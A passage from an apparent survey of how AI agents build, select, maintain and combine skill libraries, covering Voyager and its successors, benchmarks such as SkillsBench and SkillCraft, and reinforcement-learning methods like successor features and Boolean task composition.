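Much of Voyager's ability, however, was available before it had stored any skills. *Lomekwi* (2026), a study of how language-model agents discover tools, illustrates this with the task of obtaining rotten flesh. The agent has to encounter a zombie, recognise that zombies drop rotten flesh, and kill it. The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of these steps. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of meeting a zombie and an 80% chance of killing it once it knows what zombies drop. If it already knows this, its overall chance is 40%. If it has only a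 10% chance of working it out, its overall chance is 4%. GPT-4 had learned facts like this before it controlled a character, so when Voyager obtained an item for the first time, it was often using information the model already had.

The hand-written functions also accounted for much of what Voyager could do. The function for attacking a creature finds the target, fights it and collects what it drops, so it is a skill by the definition used here. Voyager without its library still had these functions, so the comparison measures the benefit of adding learned skills to a useful set that people had supplied.

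Shi, Yuan and Liu (2026) give another reason for doubt in *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks*. They ran Voyager six times with Qwen3-Coder-Next, a small open model, and found that hardly any of its stored skills were called by other skills. This suggests that nested programs may be uncommon in such a library, though it does not contradict the 2023 examples, which GPT-4 wrote and Wang and colleagues selected. Stored programs can help without nesting, because GPT-4 can copy parts of them or use them as examples of working code.

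Voyager is good evidence that a system can do many things by combining programs, especially if we count the functions that people wrote. It is weaker evidence that this breadth came from accumulating new skills. GPT-4's knowledge, a sensible order of tasks and a reliable way to detect failure appear to have mattered more. The learned library seems mainly to have saved time.

### What later agents kept

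Voyager's scores are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers have continued to use and test parts of its design in agents from 2025 and 2026. The closest successor is the Programmatic Skill Network (PSN), which Shi and colleagues designed to fix problems in Voyager's library. PSN also writes skills as code, but each skill records what must be true before it runs and what should be true afterwards, much like an option's start and stop conditions.

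PSN chooses skills by working backwards from the task. For a stone pickaxe, it searches for a skill that produces one, then for skills that supply the required cobblestone and sticks. It uses the language model to generate a new plan only when no stored skill fits. PSN thus selects skills by their expected results, while Voyager retrieves them by similarity.

When a program fails, PSN traces the failure through the skills that the program called and revises the ones at fault. It leaves reliable skills alone more often, so that one bad result doesn't damage a program that usually works. If V is a skill's success rate minus a penalty for having been tested too little, the probability of revising it is

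P = 0.9σ(5(0.6 − V)) + 0.1

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A new skill with V = 0.2 has an 89% chance of revision, compared with 21% for a skill with V = 1. PSN also merges skills that overlap. For instance, it can replace separate programs for oak and birch logs with one that takes the type of tree as an input. If performance on recent tasks then drops by more than 20%, it undoes the change.

Shi and colleagues compared PSN with Voyager and with ADAM, an agent that learns the causes and effects of 47 hand-written skills. The table shows the average number of iterations to each milestone and the number of successful runs.

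| Agent and language model | Iron tool | Diamond tool | Obsidian |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Voyager, GPT-5-mini | 34 (6 of 6) | 99 (2 of 6) | 0 of 6 |
| ADAM, GPT-5-mini | 52 (3 of 3) | 74 (3 of 3) | 0 of 3 |
| PSN, GPT-5-mini | 22 (6 of 6) | 35 (6 of 6) | 77 (1 of 6) |
| Voyager, Qwen3 | 60 (4 of 6) | 94 (1 of 6) | 0 of 6 |
| ADAM, Qwen3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| PSN, Qwen3 | 38 (6 of 6) | 49 (6 of 6) | 0 of 6 |

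In 2023, Voyager got one diamond in three runs, which looks typical beside these results. PSN did much better with the same models, so how an agent maintains its skills can matter a great deal. Repairing skills was especially important, because without it PSN still made iron tools in all three runs with GPT-5-mini but no diamond tools.

Wang and colleagues had argued that storing skills as programs would reduce forgetting. But Shi and colleagues also retested tasks that Voyager had mastered, and found that its success rate fell quickly as it learned new ones. This is surprising because Voyager keeps its old programs. One possible explanation is that as the library grows, Voyager retrieves a different five programs for the same task, so GPT-4 may write a worse program for a task it has already solved.

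Other successors no longer have the agent write its own skills. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that Odyssey has 40 basic and 183 compound skills, which its designers wrote in advance and partly carried over from Voyager. Odyssey's language model mostly retrieves and selects skills. The same survey describes ASPIRE, a robot system that tests new skills more strictly than Voyager does. After one agent repairs a program, a separate agent must reproduce the success before the repair enters the shared library.

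*VoyagerVision* (2025) kept Voyager's critic and library but added visual input. Many other Minecraft agents no longer use code for movement. *MineEvolve* (2026) notes a growing preference for pairing a language model that plans with a separate controller that acts. In *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026), a trained model turns the planner's instructions and the screen image into keyboard and mouse actions. *OpenHA* (2025) puts planning and control in a single trained model and tests such agents on more than 800 tasks. These agents need no programming interface to the game, but their skills are stored in a network's weights, so people cannot simply read or edit them.

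### Beating the game without a prepared library

Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, used Mineflayer and programs as actions, as Voyager did, but left out most of the rest of its design. They gave four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon one goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon, which comes at the end of the game's longest chain of tasks. The agents had no curriculum, no stored skills and no hand-written helper functions. They defeated the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having written 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

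People set the single objective, but the agents worked out the intermediate tasks themselves. They divided up jobs such as gathering food and making tools, and one of them located the portal to the dragon by throwing two objects that fly toward it and calculating where their paths would cross. Their general instructions were to check the results of their actions, build reusable tools and record lessons in a shared memory. No separate critic approved each program.

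Faldor and colleagues describe one run on Easy difficulty, with a model that already knew a lot about Minecraft. The run shows how far such a model can get without a prepared library, but because it had only one goal, it can't measure how many unrelated goals the agents could achieve.

The agents also built a small library of 42 helper functions that they kept available between programs, including ones for staying afloat, walking for a set time and counting items. One agent found a way around a fault in Mineflayer's crafting function, and a helper with the fix appeared in 655 programs across all four agents. A counter that stopped leftover code from earlier programs appeared in 1,519 programs. Voyager mostly stored code for complete tasks, such as making a shovel, whereas many of these helpers handled small difficulties that came up in nearly every task.

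## Whether language-model agents gain from their skill libraries

Voyager stored its skills as JavaScript programs for a single game. Agents that write software, analyze data or do office work now use a more general format, in which each skill is a folder. The main file starts with a name and a short description, followed by written instructions for a class of tasks. The folder may also hold scripts, templates and worked examples.

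At the start of a task, the agent sees only the names and descriptions of its skills. If a skill looks relevant, the agent opens its file and follows the instructions. This keeps the prompt short. The instructions in a typical public skill take up about 1,200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so 100 skills would take up 120,000 tokens, while 100 descriptions of 50 tokens each would take up only 5,000. The description serves the same purpose as an option's start condition, but it is written in ordinary prose, so the model has to judge whether it fits the situation.

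Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025. The code editor Cursor and OpenAI's Codex now use skills too (Han, Xu and colleagues, *SKILL-USE*, 2026). In *SkillsBench* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues traced the spread of public skills. October 16, 2025 was the first day with at least 100 new ones, and on April 7, 2026 people added 33,692. By then there were about two million, although the count includes copies of the same skill from different sources.

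### Lemmas that only one proof needed

Before the format existed, researchers had already questioned whether agents benefit from such collections. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn’t*, examined two systems that had reportedly improved at mathematics after building libraries. LEGO-Prover rewrites ordinary proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and saves lemmas, small results that longer proofs can use. TroVE answers math questions by writing Python programs, and saves helper functions.

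LEGO-Prover learned more than 20,000 lemmas. In the logs of its successful attempts, only 1,233 of them reached the model that wrote the final proofs, and only one appeared word for word in two proofs. TroVE finished with 15 functions. Across 3,201 questions, it reused two of them, a test for prime numbers and a test for perfect squares, in a total of three correct answers.

A library might still help if the model learned from the stored examples without copying them. To check this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave every LEGO-Prover problem its own separate store, so that nothing could pass from one problem to another. On 12 problems, this version solved only one fewer than the full system. They also stopped TroVE from using its library while keeping its 15 attempts per question. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects, for instance from 25.8% to 29.0% in number theory. The benefit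 seems to have come from making many attempts and taking a vote among the answers. The questions may also have been a poor test of reuse, since standard Python libraries already cover most of what the questions have in common.

In a follow-up, *Is This LLM Library Learning?* (2026), Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues looked for lemmas that the model had copied with small changes. One stored lemma gives a general rule for products such as (2 + 3)(2² + 3²)(2⁴ + 3⁴) = 3⁸ − 2⁸. The model copied it almost unchanged into one proof, but few other problems call for it. This was typical. When they required a close match between lemma and proof, 30% to 40% of the solved problems still used a stored lemma, but no lemma was used for more than one problem.

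### The same budget without a library

Something other than reuse must then have raised LEGO-Prover's scores. While one part of the system writes proofs, another continually generates and revises lemmas, and the original comparison left out the computation this uses. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) estimated that each LEGO-Prover attempt used about 6 to 14 times as much computation as an attempt by Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method with no library.

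The 2026 study repeated the comparison with five models. The table gives the percentage of competition problems each system proved, first when both had the same number of attempts and then when LEGO-Prover had fewer, so that the two cost about the same. The GPT-4o results come from a fifth of the test problems, and the o3-mini and Qwen3 results come from a tenth.

| Model | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal cost | Draft-Sketch-Prove |
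|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 29.3 | 23.8 | 23.1 |
| o3-mini | 27.8 | 15.3 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.6 | 15.3 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.8 | 17.5 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0 | 15.7 | 8.2 |

LEGO-Prover was ahead with four of the five models when attempts were equal, but clearly ahead only with Llama 3.1 when costs were equal. Even that advantage did not come from reusing lemmas. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues stopped lemmas from passing between problems, LEGO-Prover with Llama 3.1 solved 30.9% of the problems, about the same as the 29.0% it solved with a shared library.

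TroVE's advantage also mostly disappeared. With Llama 3.1, prompting the model 15 times without a library gave better results on nine of ten sets of questions. With CodeLlama, an older model, TroVE kept a lead on four sets. Its largest lead was in precalculus, at 20.4% against 15.4%, but it had learned only one function there across all runs, so stored functions can hardly explain the difference. On questions about tables, TroVE often reused functions, mostly simple ones for totals and medians, but on one large set it scored below plain prompting with both models.

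A third system, AgentOptimizer, built its library from practice problems and reused many of its functions, but gained nothing. With GPT-4o, it answered 64.2% of geometry questions correctly at an average cost of $11.22, while an agent that simply wrote and ran Python code answered 66.3% for $1.28. Even excluding the cost of building the library, reading it usually made answers 17% to 40% more expensive.

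These three systems all worked on mathematics or tables, mostly with models from 2024, so other libraries may still succeed. Their failure does show that comparisons have to count the resources used to write, store and read skills. As Berlot-Attwell and colleagues point out, the Voyager paper compared agents by prompting iterations, so some of Voyager's advantage may also have come from doing more work in each iteration.

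### Skills that people write

Skill folders can hold information that a model lacks, such as the quirks of a data source or the exact file format a laboratory uses. SkillsBench measures how much this helps. Its first version has 84 tasks in 11 domains, including healthcare, finance and manufacturing, and a program checks each result. The skills must apply to a class of tasks and may not contain the file names, numbers or exact commands that would solve the test task.

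Li and colleagues ran seven combinations of model and agent software on every task. Human-written skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, to 40.6%. The gain ranged from 4.5 points in software engineering, where the models already knew a lot, to 51.9 points in healthcare. In a third condition, which only five of the combinations supported, the agent had to write its own relevant procedures before starting. This lowered the average pass rate by 1.3 points. In *Library Drift*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues cite that result as a gain of 0.0, but by either figure the model-written skills did not help.

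The models sometimes wrote advice too vague to use, such as suggesting that the agent process the data with a common Python package. In specialized fields, they often failed to notice that they needed special procedures. But this condition is a weak test of a growing library, because the agent wrote its skills before attempting the task and so had no failures to correct or successes to save. Asking a model to write down what it already knows adds little, but saving a procedure that has worked could be more useful.

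In a later version of SkillsBench, with 87 tasks and 18 combinations, human-written skills gave a similar average gain of 16.6 points, and model-written skills again gave a loss. The two versions use partly different tasks, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against comparing scores from papers that used different versions.

Giving agents more instructions did not always help them more. In the later version, skills of standard length raised the pass rate by 21.5 points, but comprehensive documentation raised it by only 0.7. Tasks with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, compared with 19.0 for those with two or three. The small gain from comprehensive documentation makes it less likely that agents benefited simply from having more text in the prompt, although Li and colleagues did not test irrelevant text of the same length.

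Skills can also make agents perform worse. In the first version, 16 of the 84 tasks had lower pass rates with human-written skills, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, puts the largest loss at 39.3 points. When Li and colleagues examined such cases in the later version, they found skills that prescribed a needlessly elaborate procedure, replaced a better method the agent would have used by default, or sent it to software it could not debug. These skills described one correct method without explaining when to use a simpler one.

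### Skills that agents save from their own work

*SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for libraries that agents build themselves. Its 126 tasks are designed to be repetitive, such as analyzing the history of each of five software projects. The agent starts with basic tools that each do one thing, such as fetching a list of changes. Once it has a sequence of tool calls that works, it can save the sequence as a program and run it on the next project. A checker rejects code with syntax errors and skills whose output is mostly blank or unknown.

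The next table compares agents with and without this ability. The last column shows the change in tokens per task, averaged over the tasks that an agent solved both ways.

| Model | Solved without skills | Solved with skills | Change in tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 109 | 114 | −79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 119 | 121 | −71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 108 | 116 | −54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76 | 87 | −49% |
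| Kimi K2 | 55 | 56 | −42% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91 | 108 | −39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89 | 101 | −30% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 117 | 119 | −11% |

Every model solved at least as many tasks with skills as without, and each saved skill ran three to five times on average. The skills were reused far more than LEGO-Prover's single-use lemmas, partly because the tasks were designed for reuse. Token counts were also lower with skills, so it is hard to attribute the results to a larger budget, which could explain LEGO-Prover's results. However, these counts exclude tasks that an agent failed.

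Some of the token savings may come from writing code rather than from keeping it for reuse. An agent that uses the basic tools one at a time has to read each result and copy parts of it into the next call, while a program passes the results along itself. An agent that wrote a new program for each task and discarded it afterward would save some of the same tokens. Chen and colleagues did not test such an agent, so their experiment can't separate the two effects.

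One test measured whether skills carry over to harder tasks. With skills saved from easy tasks, Gemini 3 Pro solved 19 of 21 hard tasks, compared with 16 without them, and used 41% fewer tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved all 21, compared with 20, and used 19% fewer tokens. The hard tasks were the same kinds of task as the easy ones, with more items and steps, so the test provides little evidence about whether skills help with unfamiliar kinds of task.

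Skills that called other skills were less reliable. When Chen and colleagues allowed nesting, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 90% to 79% and its token use more than doubled, though it still used fewer tokens than it did without skills. In one failure, a basic skill returned a blank entry for a rare dog breed. A second skill crashed when it tried to split the missing text into words, which stopped a third skill from compiling the encyclopedia. If a skill depends on five others that each work 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, all five will work only 77% of the time.

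#### Skills as numbers instead of text

*CodeSkill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains skills into the agent instead of storing them in files. A model first summarizes its successful and failed attempts at programming tasks as an overall strategy, a series of subtasks and detailed steps. Other networks turn these summaries into lists of numbers that guide the model as it works. Reinforcement learning then adjusts them according to whether the code runs correctly. The agent can keep one subtask skill active over several steps and switch when something changes, such as when a program reports an error.

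CodeSkill raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, from 37.7% to 58.7%. The best ordinary reinforcement-learning method reached 49.5% with the same model. Three other models also gained more from CodeSkill than from ordinary training, by 7 to 9 points.

The form of the skills made a large difference. Wu and colleagues trained another version with written skills, keeping the number of adjustable parameters and the prompt length the same. On FullStackBench, a broad programming test, it scored 60.9%, compared with 71.5% for CodeSkill and 61.7% for reinforcement learning without skills. The written version also did slightly worse than training without skills on the six other measures. CodeSkill is good evidence that learning reusable behavior helps, but not that storing it as text does. People can't read its skills, so they are harder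 to inspect or share than a folder of written ones.

### Choosing from a large library

In most of these tests, the agent had few skills to choose from, and the right one was usually among them. A broad agent needs many more. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (January 2026), Li measured how well a model picks the right skill as the library grows. Li created up to 200 artificial skills in areas such as math, coding and translation, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the skill descriptions, and asked them to pick the skill that fitted a task. Accuracy stayed above 90% with up to 20 skills, but fell to about 20% with 200.

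The curve that Li fitted to the results is

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

where N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the size at which accuracy has halved, and γ sets how quickly it falls. For GPT-4o-mini, α is about 0.96, κ is 91.8 and γ is 1.72. The formula then gives an accuracy of about 90% with 20 skills, 71% with 50, 45% with 100 and 20% with 200. Li calls this a phase transition, meaning a sudden drop past a critical size, but on these figures the decline is spread over a wide range.

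Similar skill descriptions caused many of the errors. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always chose correctly from 20 clearly different skills. When the 20 skills instead formed 10 similar pairs, such as one skill for adding numbers and another for averaging them, accuracy fell by between 18% and 30%. In a library of 30, where each skill had two similar alternatives, GPT-4o chose correctly 70% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37%. Longer instructions made no clear difference to accuracy.

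Voyager retrieved five programs at a time instead of showing the model its whole library. Li suggests another method, choosing a category first and then a skill within it, which helped in early tests. The limit of roughly 90 skills may not generalize, because Li tested only two models, both from 2024, on artificial skills.

Selection is also difficult with real skills. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents on 84 SkillsBench tasks under several conditions. In one, the agent had to load the human-written skills for the task. In another, it could choose whether to load them. In a third, those skills were mixed with irrelevant ones from a collection of 34,000. Performance dropped substantially across these three conditions, although the right skills were available in all of them.

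#### Loading a skill and following it

An agent that finds the right skill may still ignore the instructions. Han and colleagues tested the two abilities separately, using 79 real skills and 177 tasks. They gave an agent no credit unless it opened the relevant skill. If it did, its score was

0.7 × compliance + 0.3 × restraint

where compliance is the weighted share of the required steps it carried out, and restraint is the share of the forbidden actions it avoided. An agent that opened the skill, followed 60% of the procedure and avoided 70% of the forbidden actions would score 0.63.

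The best average score was 0.613, for GPT-5.5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It opened the right skill 97% of the time but completed only 63% of the procedure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened the skill in just 32% of tasks but followed 59% of the procedure when it did, so its main weakness was failing to recognize that a skill applied. In Codex, the same model opened the right skill 65% of the time, so the software around a model affects how much it uses a library.

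These scores don't measure whether the agent completed the task. An agent can deliver a good report while skipping a required check, but the omission matters if the check was the reason for writing the skill. Han and colleagues also removed requirements that a strong model would meet without the skill, which makes the test harder than ordinary use.

#### Whether opening a skill helped

Agents open skills for some tasks and not for others, so comparing the two groups can be misleading. Suppose an agent retrieves skills mostly for easy problems. It will do better on those problems even if the skills are useless. Cho and Park (2026), in *Skill Following*, avoided this by running every task twice, with and without access to skills. They then looked only at tasks for which the agent had retrieved a skill, and calculated

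effect = (b − c) / n

where b is the number of tasks that the agent solved only with access to skills, c is the number it solved only without access, and n is the number of tasks in the group. If an agent retrieves skills for 40 tasks, and they rescue 3 answers and spoil 7, the effect is −10%.

On one set of 80 short Python problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 31.6 points more accurate when it retrieved a skill than when it did not. But on the problems where it retrieved one, it scored 9.1 points lower than it did on the same problems without access to skills. Across three such sets and 13 models, the effect was negative in 27 of 39 results, zero in 4 and positive in 8.

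The library had only nine general coding skills, and the search tool added the full text of the three best matches to the prompt, whether or not they were useful. Many of the problems were also simple enough for the models to solve unaided. The results therefore resemble SkillsBench's small gains in software engineering more than its large gains in healthcare. They show that retrieving a skill has drawbacks that the skill's benefits must outweigh.

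### Library drift and pruning

A library that only grows accumulates skills that are outdated, narrow or nearly identical. Each one makes the others harder to find and may be added to the prompt for a task where it hurts performance. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting decline library drift. It may also help explain why Voyager, as it learned new tasks, got worse at those it had already mastered.

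The proposed remedy is a system that retires skills that have not improved results, limits how many can be active at once, and guides the model in writing new ones. To decide what to retire, it logs each skill's use and scores its contribution. Across 100 rounds on a set of hard Python problems, the success rate on held-out problems rose from 25.8% to an average of 58.4% in the later rounds. When the system kept its library but didn't show the skills to the model, performance barely changed, which suggests that the skills produced the gain.

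Pruning can also hurt performance, which fell by 1.9 points when Zhang and colleagues made the system retire skills too early. A skill that fails twice may be bad, or it may have been used on two unusually hard tasks. The Programmatic Skill Network handles this uncertainty differently, by repairing weak skills and undoing changes that reduce performance.

A rule for retiring skills, like a rule for admitting them, needs a standard of usefulness. On a set of Python problems, one measure of success can serve for every skill. In a more varied library, a tax-form skill could stay because it produces correct forms and a video-editing skill because it produces good edits, with no need to compare the two. A limit on the total number of skills is harder to apply without a common scale, because the system must sometimes decide which of two unrelated skills to drop.

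### How much of the competence is in the library

SkillsBench allows a rough comparison between improving the library and improving the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, passed 11.0% of the tasks without skills and 27.7% with human-written ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.6 passed 30.6% without skills and 44.5% with them. Adding the skills raised the pass rate by 14 to 17 percentage points, and switching to the larger model raised it by 17 to 20. The gains were similar, but these skills were chosen to suit the tasks, so a general library would probably add less.

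On some tasks, agents rarely or never succeeded without the library. In the later version, it raised the pass rate on one task from 1.9% to 94.4%, and on another, which involved detecting network intrusions, from zero to 81.5%. Human-written skills can thus widen the range of tasks an agent can do, as well as make it faster. They do so without a common purpose, since more than 100 people contributed to the benchmark and a skill for one field was not meant to serve the goals of another.

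Skills that a model writes from its own successes record procedures it has already carried out, so they mostly help it repeat those procedures more reliably and with fewer tokens. In SkillCraft, GPT-5.2 used 79% fewer tokens with such skills but solved only five more tasks. Models that often failed at first had more to gain from reliability, and GLM-4.7 solved 17 more tasks.

The quality of these skills depends heavily on the model that writes them. Chen and colleagues had four models exchange skills on eight hard tasks. With skills written by Claude, every model succeeded on every task and used 54% to 81% fewer tokens. Skills written by MiniMax reduced token use by at most 18% and in the worst case increased it by 48%. A good model could make up for some weaknesses in the skills it ran, since Claude used 69% fewer tokens with Gemini's skills, while Gemini used only 15% fewer with its own.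 A library can therefore pass some of one model's competence to another, but it still needs a capable model or person to write the skills and a model that can recognize when to use them.

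## Solving new tasks by combining old skills

An agent can also take on new tasks by combining skills already in its library. It can run them in sequence, blend them to pursue several aims at once, or combine them with logical operators such as "and" and "not". Researchers have studied what each method can achieve without further learning, and have proved guarantees for blends and logical combinations.

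### Sequences and hand-offs

Skill chaining means making each skill in a sequence end where the next one can start. Long sequences are fragile even when every skill in them is good. If ten skills each succeed 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, all ten succeed 0.95¹⁰ of the time, or about 60%. For the whole sequence to succeed 95% of the time, each skill would need a success rate of about 99.5%. Some failures, such as dropping a glass, can't be retried. But if the robot can detect every failure and try the skill once more with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole sequence about 97.5%.

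Assuming that skills succeed or fail independently is also optimistic, because one skill can succeed in a way that makes the next one harder. A robot that grips a table leg slightly off center has completed the grasp but may then be unable to screw the leg in. *LodeStar* (2025), a paper on dexterous robot hands, calls these "hand-off" failures.

One remedy is to train each skill from a wider range of starting states. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* that this works only for short sequences, because the range has to grow with every skill added to the chain. They instead trained skills to end in a narrower set of states. Their method solved two furniture-assembly tasks on which earlier chaining methods had failed.

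*Value-Informed Skill Chaining for Policy Learning of Long-Horizon Tasks with Surgical Robot* (2023) trains each skill to end in a state from which the robot is likely to complete all the remaining subtasks, not just the next one.

Such training makes a chain more reliable but specializes the skills to that chain. A gripping skill that always leaves a needle at the right angle for stitching may leave it at the wrong angle for handing it to a surgeon. The skill then includes part of the whole task's objective. A separate policy that carries the robot from the end of one skill to the start of the next would leave the original skills unchanged, but the robot has to learn that policy too.

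### Blending skills through their rewards

An agent that can walk and grasp should be able to do both at once, but running the two skills in turn won't achieve that. Averaging their movements can also fail, because the average of two good ways of grasping a cup may miss it.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, combined skills through their rewards instead. They assume that the environment stays the same from task to task and that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of features:

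r = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …

The features φ describe what happened in the step, such as whether the agent picked up a can. The weights w set how much each feature is worth in the current task, so a new task is defined by a new set of weights.

For each stored policy π, the agent learns the successor features ψ, which are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. Since every reward is a sum with the same weights, so is the value of the action:

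Q(s, a) = ψ₁w₁ + ψ₂w₂ + …

The agent can therefore use a few multiplications to work out how well an old policy would do on a new task, without trying it. At each step, it does this for every stored policy and every available action, then takes the action with the highest value under any policy. This rule is called generalized policy improvement.

Suppose a robot has learned one policy for collecting cans, with weights of 1 for cans and 0 for bottles, and another for collecting bottles, with the weights reversed. Its new task weights cans and bottles equally, and it has reached a junction. The table gives invented successor features for each direction.

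| Direction | Then follow the can policy | Then follow the bottle policy | Best value with weights 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Left | 5 cans, 0 bottles | 1 can, 1 bottle | 5 |
| Ahead | 4 cans, 3 bottles | 2 cans, 4 bottles | 7 |
| Right | 1 can, 2 bottles | 0 cans, 5 bottles | 5 |

The can policy would go left and the bottle policy would go right, and either would earn 5 in the new task. The rule sends the robot straight ahead, which neither policy would have done. If the robot instead lost a point for each bottle, the weights would be 1 and −1, and the rule would send it left using the same stored numbers.

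#### What the guarantee covers

Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the stored values are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as every stored policy from every state. In the example, the robot can expect at least 7, because it could go ahead and then follow the can policy, and it may do better by switching later. If the stored values can be wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε when γ is 0.9.

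Doing at least as well as some poor policies is not much of an achievement, so a second theorem compares the combined policy with the best possible one. The loss is at most

2(φ_max · d + ε) / (1 − γ)

where φ_max is the largest size the features can have and d is the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has learned a policy. With γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1 and no errors, a new task at a distance of 0.1 loses at most 2. The equal weighting in the example is at a distance of 1 from both old tasks, so the limit is 20. That promises nothing, because no policy could earn more than about 14 under those conditions. The theorem is useful only when the library already contains a solution to a similar task.

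In practice, the method can do much better than its worst case. Barreto and colleagues tested it in a building with four rooms and three classes of objects, whose values changed every 20,000 steps to create a new task. Across 250 tasks, its average return was more than twice that of another method that reused old policies, which in turn earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. Reuse gave the agent a better starting point on each task, and it kept learning from there.

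In another experiment, a simulated robot arm learned to reach 4 of 12 targets. As it learned those four, it also got better at reaching the other eight, which it never practiced and had no policies for. The designers had helped by using the distances to all 12 targets as features.

The choice of features limits which rewards the method can express. For example, if the features are the cans and bottles collected, no weighting of them can express a reward for collecting matching pairs. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, notes that a version of the method that learns a policy for every weighting learns optimal policies only for rewards that are weighted sums of the features. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantees still hold for other rewards.

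#### The option keyboard

*The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to options. It compares basic skills to piano keys and blended skills to chords. Each basic skill has its own reward, which also applies to an extra action for stopping, so a blend of two skills gets its stopping rule from both. A controller, called the player, chooses the weights for a blend. The keyboard runs the blended skill until stopping has the highest value, and then the player chooses new weights.

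The keyboard can produce many behaviours from a few basic options. In one test, an agent had to keep its levels of two nutrients within bounds by picking up different foods. At any moment, it might seek, avoid or ignore each nutrient. With ten nutrients, a separate option for every combination of these preferences would mean 3¹⁰, or 59,049, options, whereas the keyboard would need only ten basic ones, each evaluated for all ten nutrients.

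In another test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk in three directions, 120 degrees apart, and then had to reach a target that kept moving. Agents that could blend the three skills did better than one that could only choose among them. An agent with eight directions to choose from took longer to learn than one with four, but performed better in the end. The robot mostly used the original skills to walk in or near the three original directions, and blends to walk in the directions between them.

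Blending takes no learning here, but the player still has to learn from the task reward which blend to use. The task reward also doesn't have to be a weighted sum of features, because the player can change the weights as it goes.

The quality of the blends still depends on the basic skills. People designed these skills in the early work, but in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021), the agent discovers options from the structure of its environment, much as Wayfarer does. Even with good basic skills, generalized policy improvement may not find the best policy. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) describes how to choose basic policies so that the keyboard can produce an optimal policy for every reward that is a weighted sum of the features.

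### Combining tasks with "and", "or" and "not"

Weights express how much things matter, but some instructions are logical, such as "fetch something blue that isn't square". Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, gave these words an exact meaning for tasks. Their agent always ends in one of several goal states, and a task divides these into wanted and unwanted ones, with a high reward for the first and a low reward for the second. For two tasks A and B, the reward at each goal is:

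- A or B: the larger of the two rewards
- A and B: the smaller of the two rewards
- not A: the high reward plus the low reward, minus A's reward

The "not" rule swaps the two rewards by subtracting a goal's reward in task A from their sum. If the rewards are 2 and −0.1, a goal worth 2 in task A is worth (2 − 0.1) − 2 = −0.1 in "not A".

Ordinary value functions are not enough to carry out such combinations. For example, suppose an agent starts in the bottom-right of four rooms arranged in a square. It has learned one task, to reach either top room, and another, to reach either left room. The nearest goals for these tasks are the top-right and bottom-left rooms, so the learned values provide no information about the top-left room, the only one that satisfies both tasks.

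Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore have the agent learn a separate value for every goal, including the unwanted ones. While learning about one goal, it gets a large penalty for ending at another. It can then apply the three rules to each goal's values and head for the goal with the highest result. In the table, each step subtracts 0.1 from the value, and the agent is 2 steps from the middle of its own room, 6 from the middle of each neighboring room and 12 from the middle of the top-left room.

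| Goal | Top | Left | Top and left | Top or left | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Top-left room | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| Top-right room | 1.4 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| Bottom-left room | −0.7 | 1.4 | −0.7 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| Bottom-right room | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.8 |

For "top and left", the highest value is 0.8, so the agent goes to the top-left room. For "neither", it stays in the bottom-right room, which was not a goal of either original task.

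The number of tasks grows extremely quickly with the number of base tasks. Each base task marks a goal as wanted or unwanted, so K base tasks can distinguish 2ᴷ goals. A new task can be any subset of those goals, which gives 2^(2ᴷ) tasks. Two base tasks give 16, three give 256 and four give 65,536. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also applied the method to a video game with blue, beige and purple squares and circles. After learning to collect blue objects and to collect squares, the agent could collect blue squares, or objects that were blue or square but not both, with no more training.

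#### What the large numbers count

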